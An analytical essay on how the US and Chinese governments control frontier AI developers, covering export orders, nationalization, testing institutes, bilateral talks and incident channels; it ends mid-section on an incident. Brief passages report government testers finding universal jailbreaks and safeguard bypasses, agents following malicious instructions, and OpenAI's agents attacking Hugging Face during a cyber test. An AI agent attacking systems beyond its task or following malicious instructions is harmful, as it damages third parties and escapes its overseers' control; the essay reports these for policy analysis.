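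The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce relied partly on a rule that treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model, and Harvard Law Review notes that the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but applied its order to foreigners from all countries. Rozenshtein considered the authority at least plausible, but pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to cover remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law did.

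A company sued over the order on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the episode doesn't show whether such an order would survive a court challenge from a developer determined to fight it.

After the order, the R Street Institute argued that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints, as there are with chips. But Anthropic's own servers proved to be an effective chokepoint. The argument is much stronger for models that developers have published or spies have stolen, because those no longer depend on the company's servers.

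The episode is weaker evidence about agreements between countries. The US government acted alone, for its own reasons, and ended the controls after 18 days, when it was satisfied. A partner in a joint pause would need to know that the US would keep its companies stopped even after it wanted to let them resume.

### Jurisdiction and ownership

The US government issued the order using its jurisdiction, the legal power to make and enforce rules for people and property on its territory. It didn't need to own Anthropic. Ownership is the right to decide what happens to a particular asset, so if the government bought OpenAI, it could run the company as it liked but would gain no power over a startup founded the following year.

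How much of a country's AI development a state can bind depends mainly on its jurisdiction. A government that bought all six members of the Frontier Model Forum would still need a law to stop a seventh company from training a frontier model. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the owner of the country's fissionable material and prohibited private production of it. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence, but the government could still set rules for all of them.

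State ownership can make rules easier to apply. An owner can read the training records and replace the managers, while a regulator has to know what to ask for, and the company can delay its answer or go to court. If the state owned all the leading developers, it could also end the commercial race between them, so none would have a reason to break a domestic limit before its rivals did.

Nationalizing AI companies would be enormously expensive because the US Constitution requires just compensation for property that the government takes. Business Standard put Anthropic's latest valuation in June at over $900 billion. A president would also need authority from Congress. When Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills without it during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no power to do so.

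A government can also get a veto without buying the whole company. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for golden shares, which would let governments block corporate decisions that threaten public safety. China already uses small stakes in a similar way. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and received a seat on its board. But a golden share binds only the company that issues it, so other developers remain unbound, as they do when the government owns one company outright.

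### The case for a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government AI project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected one to begin by 2027 or 2028, probably as a joint effort between the state and the leading companies. He thought private companies couldn't protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and that no chief executive should control a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. He argued that if the United States was ahead, it could use some of its lead to work on safety and offer China a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits.

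The security argument doesn't require a merger, because Congress could make companies protect their models better before they train more powerful ones. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks members of both parties might support this. Aschenbrenner's point about using a lead to slow down is stronger, because a single project could do so without losing ground to an American rival. But the people running it would still have to want to slow down, and Aschenbrenner favours the project largely because he thinks the United States must stay ahead of China.

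Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, tentatively argued against merging the leading developers in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). It argued that a merger would end the race between Western companies but might intensify the one with China. The effect on security was also unclear, because a single project would have fewer places to defend but would attract more determined spies. The clearest effect would be to concentrate power, because whoever ran the only project would have no domestic competitor with comparable models, and fewer people outside it could check what it was doing.

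Taking AI away from a few rich owners spreads power only if the officials who receive it answer to more people than the owners did. This complicates the argument for nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), which says that oligarchs shouldn't hold a weapon of mass destruction.

The US government may never need to bring AI development into a single project. It mainly wants control over particular things, such as cyberattacks, weapons and what reaches China, and soft nationalization can provide this while leaving most civilian uses alone. Ownership adds less once officials have that control, and shareholders would resist it. Those who expect full nationalization can reply that soft nationalization might only be a step toward it, because these obstacles would matter little if officials came to see AI as a threat to the country's survival.

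In The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, expects US control to grow in stages. It would start with reporting and testing, then extend to government permission for some training runs and releases, and later to classified projects and priority access to chips and power. Formal nationalization would follow only if these measures failed or a crisis struck, for instance if officials learned too late about a major training run. In June, the Commerce Department restricted a release before the law established who had the authority to do so. Triolo thinks the confusion will lead to demands for a formal review process.

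Triolo prefers the term "state steering" for China. Beijing can already influence companies through model registration, public contracts and access to computing power, so it has less need to take them over. Seizing a leading developer could also drive away the researchers who made it valuable. He concludes that China may be further from formal nationalization than many American analysts assume, though Beijing has more influence over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones.

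Soft nationalization has been the better forecast so far, although Aschenbrenner's dates haven't passed. But it is selective, because a government that controls companies through contracts and private letters can restrict one developer further and leave another alone, as Washington did in June.

### When the state is also the developer

A government that owns its AI developers has to police itself. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974, partly because critics thought the commission was too lenient. In 1989 FBI agents raided Rocky Flats, a government-owned nuclear weapons plant in Colorado, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. The raid shows that one part of a government can police another if it is independent enough, but the plant had been running for more than thirty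 years by then. Fines would also deter state-owned developers much less, since the government would in effect be paying itself.

Governments tend to exempt their armed forces from rules that bind everyone else. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers civilian companies widely but doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Rivals may also see a state project as a weapons programme. Triolo reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the US National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China, and that Chinese analysts take this as evidence that Washington puts national security above a company's own principles. American analysts often treat Chinese AI companies as if they were nationalized. Triolo says there is no evidence that these companies are deeply involved in China's military industry, but a US official told Reuters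 in 2025 that DeepSeek was supporting the Chinese military.

If Beijing saw American nationalization as preparation for war, it would have a strong reason to speed up its own AI work. Washington would then control American developers more firmly but have less chance of a deal to restrain Chinese ones. Even soft nationalization could push AI development out of Washington's reach. Triolo expects some foreign customers to move to openly released Chinese models, which US officials can't switch off.

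### What a president can promise

In the United States, a president's promise to another country doesn't automatically bind anyone at home. The Supreme Court made this clear in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled that American courts must reconsider the cases of 51 Mexican citizens on death row, because officials hadn't told them of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the United States under international law, but held that American courts couldn't enforce it without an act of Congress. It also held that the president couldn't make the ruling enforceable on his own, and Texas executed José Medellín that August.

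An AI agreement could run into the same problem. Suppose Trump promised Xi that no American company would use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. OpenAI would have to comply only if an existing statute let the president impose the limit, if Congress passed a new statute, or if the promise were a treaty that American courts could apply directly. The export controls that Commerce used in June restrict who receives a technology. They don't obviously allow officials to stop an American company from training a model in Ohio with American staff.

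The president has much more power over the armed forces. As commander-in-chief, he could, without a new law, order them to keep humans involved in military decisions. So a presidential promise may be easiest to carry out for military AI, which governments are most inclined to exempt.

Neither kind of promise would reliably bind the next president, who could revoke the order as Trump revoked Biden's. A statute lasts longer, but a later Congress can repeal it. Congress can also override a treaty under American law, though the country would still have broken its promise abroad. Contracts offer a little more protection. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for damages after Congress changed accounting rules that regulators had promised to savings banks, but the banks didn't get the old rules back.

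Amodei's proposals of 30 November would write limits into law. InfoCom reports that they include a 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a more capable model to improve future ones, and a power to block training when safeguards lag behind a model's abilities. Unlike the White House accord, such a law would apply to companies that refused to sign any agreement and to companies founded later.

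The president can veto a bill, however, and Trump opposes binding AI rules. Wiblin expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after November's elections. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, which a minority can use to block a bill, but 11 Republican senators and 40 House Republicans to override a veto. Wiblin thinks it would be hard to win that many Republicans without weakening the rules until they were of little use, though narrower measures such as whistleblower protections might pass. A treaty would face the same problem, because it needs the support of the president and 67 senators.

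### Who can commit China

Xi faces no opposition party or independent court, so Beijing could probably impose a limit on its companies more easily than Washington could. But its current rules don't set one. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public but not research that a company keeps to itself, so a Chinese developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without being subject to them.

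Responsibility for AI is also spread across several bodies. The Cyberspace Administration of China registers public AI services, while other ministries promote the industry and local governments compete to attract it. An official from one of these bodies may sign an agreement that the others have little reason to enforce.

China's armed forces answer to the Central Military Commission, under the Party's leadership, not to the civilian ministries. In January 2011 they test-flew a new stealth fighter during a visit by the US Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, who said afterwards that the civilian leaders had seemed surprised when he raised it. Xi chairs the commission and has since tightened his control over the military, so a promise from him would be more likely to bind it than one from a ministry.

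For this reason Triolo attaches importance to rumours that Cai Qi, one of Xi's most trusted colleagues, would join the AI talks with Washington. His presence would suggest that Xi backed whatever the Chinese side promised. American officials would still have to find out whether a military laboratory had received the order and obeyed it.

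## Who has the technical knowledge

A government that can order its developers to stop must also know when to do so, and critics of official channels doubt that it would. They argue that useful safety exchange requires inside knowledge of current models, and that because most people with this knowledge work for companies, talks between officials will achieve less than talks between companies.

Technical knowledge includes how models are built, how to test them, and how threats work. Companies have nearly all the knowledge of how models are built, including the training data, the architecture, and the safeguards and their weak points. This knowledge goes out of date quickly, so an engineer who joined the government two years ago may know little about this year's models. Companies also know how to test models well, but so do nonprofits such as METR and several government institutes. Knowledge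 of threats includes what a terrorist would still need to learn after reading everything public about nuclear weapons. Governments keep the most important parts of it secret, so most AI companies don't have them. Knowledge of biological threats is more scattered, because universities and public health laboratories hold much of it.

The critics' premise is therefore right about building models, partly right about testing them, and wrong about nuclear threats. How much this matters depends on the task. Repairing a flaw in a model's safeguards requires knowing how they work, but researchers can compare test methods with foreign colleagues without knowing how a model was trained.

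### Testing for nuclear risks

The clearest case of a government knowing more than a company is the National Nuclear Security Administration's testing of Anthropic's models. The agency, part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, it and the national laboratories have assessed the models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026). Anthropic couldn't have done all of this alone, because the information that would most help a bomb-maker is classified.

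The two sides also developed a classifier that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The agency supplied indicators that distinguish questions about weapons from questions about reactors or medicine, and Anthropic built the classifier. In August 2025 the company reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. Other developers can learn the method through the Frontier Model Forum.

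This was cooperation between a government and a company in the same country. American officials wouldn't show Chinese officials their classified test questions, but the two sides might still compare how they choose questions and score answers. The Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear risks could be the easiest early subject for the two countries, since neither wants such abilities to spread. It expects cyber risks to be much harder, because Washington already accuses Beijing of hacking American infrastructure and stealing American technology.

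### The expertise-authority gap in Washington

The Asia Society describes an expertise-authority gap in both governments, where the people who can evaluate models are not the people with power over them. It argues that this gap can make cooperation fail even when both presidents want it, because nobody below them can turn a promise into thresholds, tests and decisions.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most experience of testing frontier models. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models, but the agreements are voluntary, and the centre can't block a release.

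The government's treatment of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June shows how little influence CAISI had. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the Commerce Department restricted it, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. But the decision came out of a struggle between people close to the president, including David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jeffrey Kessler's testimony that such assessments were CAISI's job can still be true if officials read its findings but gave them little weight.

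CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April 2026, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reported that Arvind Raman would become acting director while still running the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while officials carried out a new executive order.

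In November the centre still had no permanent director and was not publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this will let politics influence the findings, while others hope that it will bring the centre attention and money. Either could happen, but a foreign government has less reason to trust test results when it can't read them and the body that produced them answers informally to the president's staff.

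Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. At a House hearing in July, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract them for temporary "tours of duty", which would also keep its knowledge of models up to date. A bill before Congress would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, but the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the centre would need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

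Other agencies have more power but know less about models. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy for the White House, helped draft the June order and wanted to lead on frontier AI, though its normal work is defending networks. The State Department's arms control specialists would be better suited to talks about military AI than to talks about when a company may release a product. Bessent leads the negotiations with China, but his staff is small and the Treasury has rarely dealt with AI.

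In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force reports directly to Trump and Wiles, so it has plenty of authority, but none of its four leaders is from CAISI. They are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

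### Classified tests under the June order

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave more of the testing to agencies that already had authority. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

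All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it as a basis for compulsory licensing. The order doesn't name CAISI, but the Commerce Department has a consulting role through NIST's director, and the Asia Society expected CAISI to help coordinate the tests. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

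The order narrows the gap for cyber risks because the NSA has skilled staff, secret information about threats, and influence over the rest of the government. The order does much less for biological risks or the risk of models escaping their developers' control, which a test of hacking ability would only partly measure.

The order could make Washington much better at testing models for its own purposes, but it could also make exchange with other countries harder. US officials can't show China a classified benchmark, and the NSA is an awkward partner for Chinese engineers because it breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones. The Asia Society doesn't consider the NSA a natural participant in the early talks.

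### Britain's AI Security Institute

The critics' objection that governments can't attract technical staff is weakest against Britain, where the AI Security Institute has built up such a staff. According to Transformer, the institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. ABC News puts the funding ratio at about eight to one. The ratios differ mainly because Transformer includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan in CAISI's budget, bringing it to $15 million. Both imply that the British institute has between $80 million and $90 million a year.

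Its published work suggests that the money has bought real skill. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also found that the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A company could measure this for its own models but would find it harder to publish a comparison with its competitors'.

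Companies also use the institute's findings. Transformer notes that OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This is imperfect evidence of CAISI's ability, since companies choose what to list and CAISI may report some findings only in private. But the listed vulnerabilities show that government testers can find flaws that a developer's own staff missed.

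The British institute has no more legal power over developers than CAISI, but it has better access to people in power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. This suggests that CAISI's weakness comes largely from Washington's choices about money and whom to listen to, rather than from limits all governments share. The comparison doesn't show that a government can learn how models are built without the developers' help.

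### China's institutes

China's government has a similar gap. The Asia Society finds that no single Chinese body both specialises in evaluating frontier models and has authority over the other bodies involved.

| Chinese body | What it contributes | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Registers public AI services and requires security assessments | Concentrates on content, algorithms and data |
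| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Also promotes the industry |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Planning, investment and data centres | Isn't mainly a technical agency |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in international talks | Can't direct the other bodies and relies on outside experts |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cyber and intelligence expertise | Less visible to foreign negotiators |
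| Armed forces | Track commercial AI for military use | Work through a separate chain of command |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Connects research institutes, several of which test models | Has no regulatory authority and runs no tests itself |

CnAISDA, China's apparent counterpart to CAISI, was unveiled around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. To agree on a test with a Chinese partner, CAISI would probably have to choose one of the members. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also a member, would be an awkward choice because the United States put it on its export blacklist in 2025.

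Several Chinese institutions have relevant expertise. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks with Concordia AI, an organisation that connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers. Two months later, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a framework that covers cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, as well as loss of control. So Chinese and American experts would recognise many of the same risks. But the Asia Society doubts that Chinese testers work as closely with developers as CAISI does, or that they have comparable arrangements for testing models under classified conditions.

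Access to models is also unequal. Most leading Chinese models are openly released, so CAISI can download and test them without permission. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on US frontier models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof of American superiority. Chinese testers can't examine closed American models in the same way. When Chinese researchers argue that they need access to judge safety, officials in Washington may see this as a request for valuable technology. Sending experts to talks won't help much if one side's experts can't examine the other's models.

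### Who went to Geneva

The first US-Chinese government talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, led to no lasting process. Analysts disagree about who attended, so it is hard to tell from the talks whether technical staff make a difference.

MacCarthy and Schonander say the United States sent technical experts to the Geneva talks, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. They think this mismatch shifted the discussion from AI risks to politics and trade. The Asia Society says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" in Geneva. It says the channel didn't survive the change of US administration mainly because diplomats and National Security Council staff ran it.

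Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as an expert. In both accounts, one official from the White House and one from the State Department led the American delegation. Of the two, Chhabra trained as a lawyer and Center as a historian, though both had specialised in technology policy. Other members of the delegation may have known more about AI, but the US institute that became CAISI was only about six months old and had little experience of testing models. MacCarthy and Schonander could be right that the Americans knew more about AI than their counterparts, and the Asia Society could also be right that neither side brought people who tested frontier models for a living.

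The two accounts lead to different advice. If the problem was a mismatch, Washington could send a similar team again and press Beijing to send scientists. If both delegations were generalists, each government would first need an institution like Britain's, with permission to take part in talks. In that case, we can learn little from Geneva about what well-staffed official talks could achieve, because nobody has tried them.

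The talks may also have failed for a reason other than a lack of expertise. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials see American proposals for limits as a trap. If so, Chinese engineers would have had the same instructions as the diplomats. However, the newspaper's named sources on the talks are American, and a Chinese participant might describe the talks differently.

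That November, the two presidents nevertheless agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. They didn't need anyone to evaluate a model to reach that understanding, but for an agreement to stop training any model that passes a certain test, each side would need people able to judge the test.

Vice-Premier He Lifeng led China's team and Bessent led the US team at the September 2026 trade negotiations in New York, where officials discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Both have real authority, but neither comes from a body that tests models. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Bessent has since said he expects the countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release. As of 17 November, officials had not said publicly who would staff the new channel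 for warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

MacCarthy and Schonander want experts from government agencies to meet regularly and share methods without bargaining over them. One subject they suggest is how to keep safeguards working in openly released models, which neither country knows how to do. These meetings require much less authority than a limit on development, since the experts only need permission to talk and each side decides for itself what to adopt.

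### Nuclear laboratories after the Cold War

American and Russian nuclear scientists had that permission in the 1990s, and their work can be used to compare technical and diplomatic contact. The collapse of the Soviet Union left hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium at sites with weak security and poor records. The US government feared that someone would steal enough for a bomb.

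The Pentagon began with a government-to-government programme, negotiating with Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy. Until January 1995 the ministry refused to let Americans into the sites that held weapons-usable material, so the early work in Russia dealt with low-enriched uranium, which can't be used directly in a bomb.

Meanwhile the weapons laboratories had been making their own contacts. In *Doomed to Cooperate* (2016), Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, traces these contacts to the joint nuclear tests of 1988, where American and Soviet weapons scientists worked side by side. In February 1992 he visited Sarov, the secret city where Soviet scientists had designed their first atomic bomb. The laboratories started with joint physics experiments, which posed little risk to either side's secrets. By Hecker's account, the trust they built through this work allowed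 them to raise the more delicate subject of how the Russians guarded their nuclear material. In 1994 the US Energy Department let its laboratories start a security programme directly with Russian institutes.

The US General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, compared the programmes in March 1996. In fiscal years 1991 to 1995, the government-to-government programme committed $59 million in four former Soviet countries but spent about $4 million, or 7%. The laboratories committed $17 million in 1994 and 1995 and spent $14 million, or 82%. They had improved security at two research reactors and begun supplying equipment for detecting nuclear material to several Russian defence sites.

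The laboratories did better by these figures, but the real difference was smaller. Spending doesn't measure how much material was secured, and research reactors were easier places to start than weapons plants. The Pentagon also had to negotiate legal agreements with four new governments, while the laboratories started later, when relations were better established. The Pentagon's programme was catching up by the time of the audit, as Russian officials had agreed in January 1995 to improvements at five high-priority sites.

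Trust between scientists didn't get the Americans access to every building either. The Energy Department took over the Pentagon's programme and merged the two, and in 2001 the auditors found that it had installed complete or partial security systems for 192 of the 603 tonnes of material that needed them. Russia still hadn't granted access to 104 of the 252 buildings concerned. Hecker complained that year that Washington had damaged the relationship by coming to treat the Russians as contractors to supervise instead of partners. He had reason to prefer the original partnership, which he had helped build, and the auditors' figures show that Russian secrecy was also a serious obstacle.

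A similar exchange with China was more fragile. In the mid-1990s, Los Alamos and two other US laboratories began working with the academy that designs China's nuclear weapons and with other Chinese institutes. In 1998 they demonstrated equipment for guarding and tracking nuclear material at an institute near Beijing. The next year a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchange ended, even though the best-known alleged theft, of information about the W-88 warhead, predated it. The two governments later resumed work on nuclear security through official agreements and opened a joint training centre in Beijing in 2016.

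All of these laboratories belonged to states, and the scientists needed their governments' permission to meet. The cases therefore provide little evidence on whether companies cooperate better than governments. They do show that specialists can sometimes move faster than diplomats, though politicians can still stop them.

Nuclear laboratories also had an advantage that CAISI lacks, because their scientists had designed the weapons. If CAISI and a Chinese institute met on similar terms, they could compare tests, but they would often need company engineers to explain why a model had failed one. Those engineers would know valuable trade secrets and be meeting with a rival country's experts, so after the next spying scandal they could expect the same suspicion the laboratories faced in 1999.

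## How quickly and how openly governments act

Critics of official channels also say that governments are too slow. Whether they are right depends on whether a government is trying to notice an event, warn others about it, agree with them on a response, or compel someone to act. One of these may take hours and another years.

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 shows that a government can act at home well before it warns other countries. The reactor exploded early on 26 April, and the plant's staff knew at once that something had gone badly wrong. About 36 hours later, the Soviet authorities began evacuating nearly 50,000 people from the neighbouring city of Pripyat. But they told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, more than a day after the evacuation began and after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Secrecy therefore delayed the warning more than slow procedure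 did. Governments then responded unusually fast. By 26 September they had agreed on a treaty requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and it came into force a month later.

In an AI incident, the best evidence is usually in the developer's logs. An official warning has to go from the developer to its own government, then to a foreign government, and then to whoever can act on it. A developer that phones the victim directly avoids most of these steps. Governments have the advantage later, when someone has to order a response.

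### US-Chinese talks since 2023

The US and China trust each other little, so their talks are a hard test of official speed.

| Date | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet at Woodside, California | They authorise official talks on AI |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | No lasting process |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Peru | They agree that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
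| 2025 to early 2026 | The Trump administration doesn't continue the dialogue | None |
| May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | They agree to start new talks on AI safety |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators meet, then Trump and Xi meet in Washington | First new AI dialogue, and an agreement to set up an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | A pledge of more cooperation, and an unwritten understanding on military AI |
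| 27 November 2026 | Reported date of the next dialogue | Unconfirmed |

The longest gap followed a change of government. Of the 36 months between the Woodside and Shenzhen meetings, 18 passed between the nuclear agreement and the next agreement to talk. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but they hadn't seemed particularly interested. Faster procedures would have saved little time, because one side didn't want to negotiate.

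Once the US and Chinese governments both wanted talks, they moved faster. By May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, officials were exploring an emergency channel. At the Beijing summit that month, the two countries agreed to new safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry said they held the first dialogue during the trade negotiations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Days later, the two presidents agreed to set up the incident channel.

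Trade officials were no faster than those in the AI dialogue. The May summit also led to a US-Chinese Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The AI dialogue had met almost two months earlier.

The presidents reached their understanding on military AI quickly too, but they left most of it undefined. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on television on 20 November, and VOA, a US government broadcaster, noted that it had appeared in no written statement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". The broader wording might cover a drone choosing a target, while the narrower wording might cover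 only the launch of an operation. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

In its account of the meeting between Trump and Xi, China said that AI should remain under human control but didn't mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. We can therefore infer little from the understanding about how quickly the two countries could agree on a detailed limit.

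### The November dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments had promised another dialogue by the end of November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had confirmed it for 27 November. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary dated 24 November, still described the meeting as upcoming.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue meeting took place, as neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. China's Commerce Ministry reported the first meeting of a bilateral working group on agriculture a day after it ended on 24 November, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. But the ministry took six days to announce the Board of Trade's first meeting, so a short silence is only weak evidence that the AI dialogue was delayed.

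There is no public evidence that the incident channel works either. Bessent spoke about it on 10 November without saying whether it was operational, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

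The delay isn't unusual for a hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, important messages between the United States and the Soviet Union took hours to arrive. The two countries agreed on a direct line on 20 June 1963, and it was working by 30 August, about ten weeks later. About the same amount of time had passed between the September summit and early December 2026. But the Cold War line needed cables and teleprinters, while the AI channel mainly needs rules about when to use it.

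The analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would first have to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the threshold to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

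China may be closer to meeting Triolo's first condition. All three of its AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting, according to a commentary by the US research organisation RAND, *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). In the United States, a California law passed in 2025 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to a state agency. A federal official who relied on such a report might learn of the incident too late to warn Beijing.

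Governments can also refuse to use a channel that works. In August 2022 China suspended several sets of military talks after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The following February, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. An AI hotline would matter most when relations are this tense. If AI agents from one country got into the other's power grid, for example, the first government would need to convince the second that it hadn't ordered an attack.

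Military contacts have since resumed. A crisis communication group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and officers held maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Regular meetings can build habits that survive a small dispute, but the events of 2022 suggest those habits may not survive a large one.

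### Four months of negotiation and four months of AI progress

The two governments agreed on an incident channel about four months after their agreement in Beijing. By some estimates, the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles in about the same time.

Researchers measure AI capability by the longest tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that this length doubles every 4.2 months for cyber tasks at an 80% success rate. With a doubling time of four months, task length would grow eightfold during a year of negotiations and about 23-fold during a gap as long as the 18-month one in the US-Chinese talks.

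Nobody measured a doubling between May and September. METR, whose tests provide the underlying data, considers results above 16 hours unreliable on its current set of tasks, and the best models had already reached that level by May. A model that can work for twice as long also isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The four-month gap partly reflects the presidents' schedules, since they announced their agreements when they happened to meet.

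Delay also harms some agreements more than others. A ban on models that pass a certain test might become obsolete, because several developers could build such models while officials were still negotiating how to run the test, whereas a warning channel doesn't become obsolete as models improve. Governments can reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on a quick way to update the rules. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without each country having to ratify the change.

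### Companies on the same clock

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows how quickly companies noticed and reported one serious incident. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform from 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

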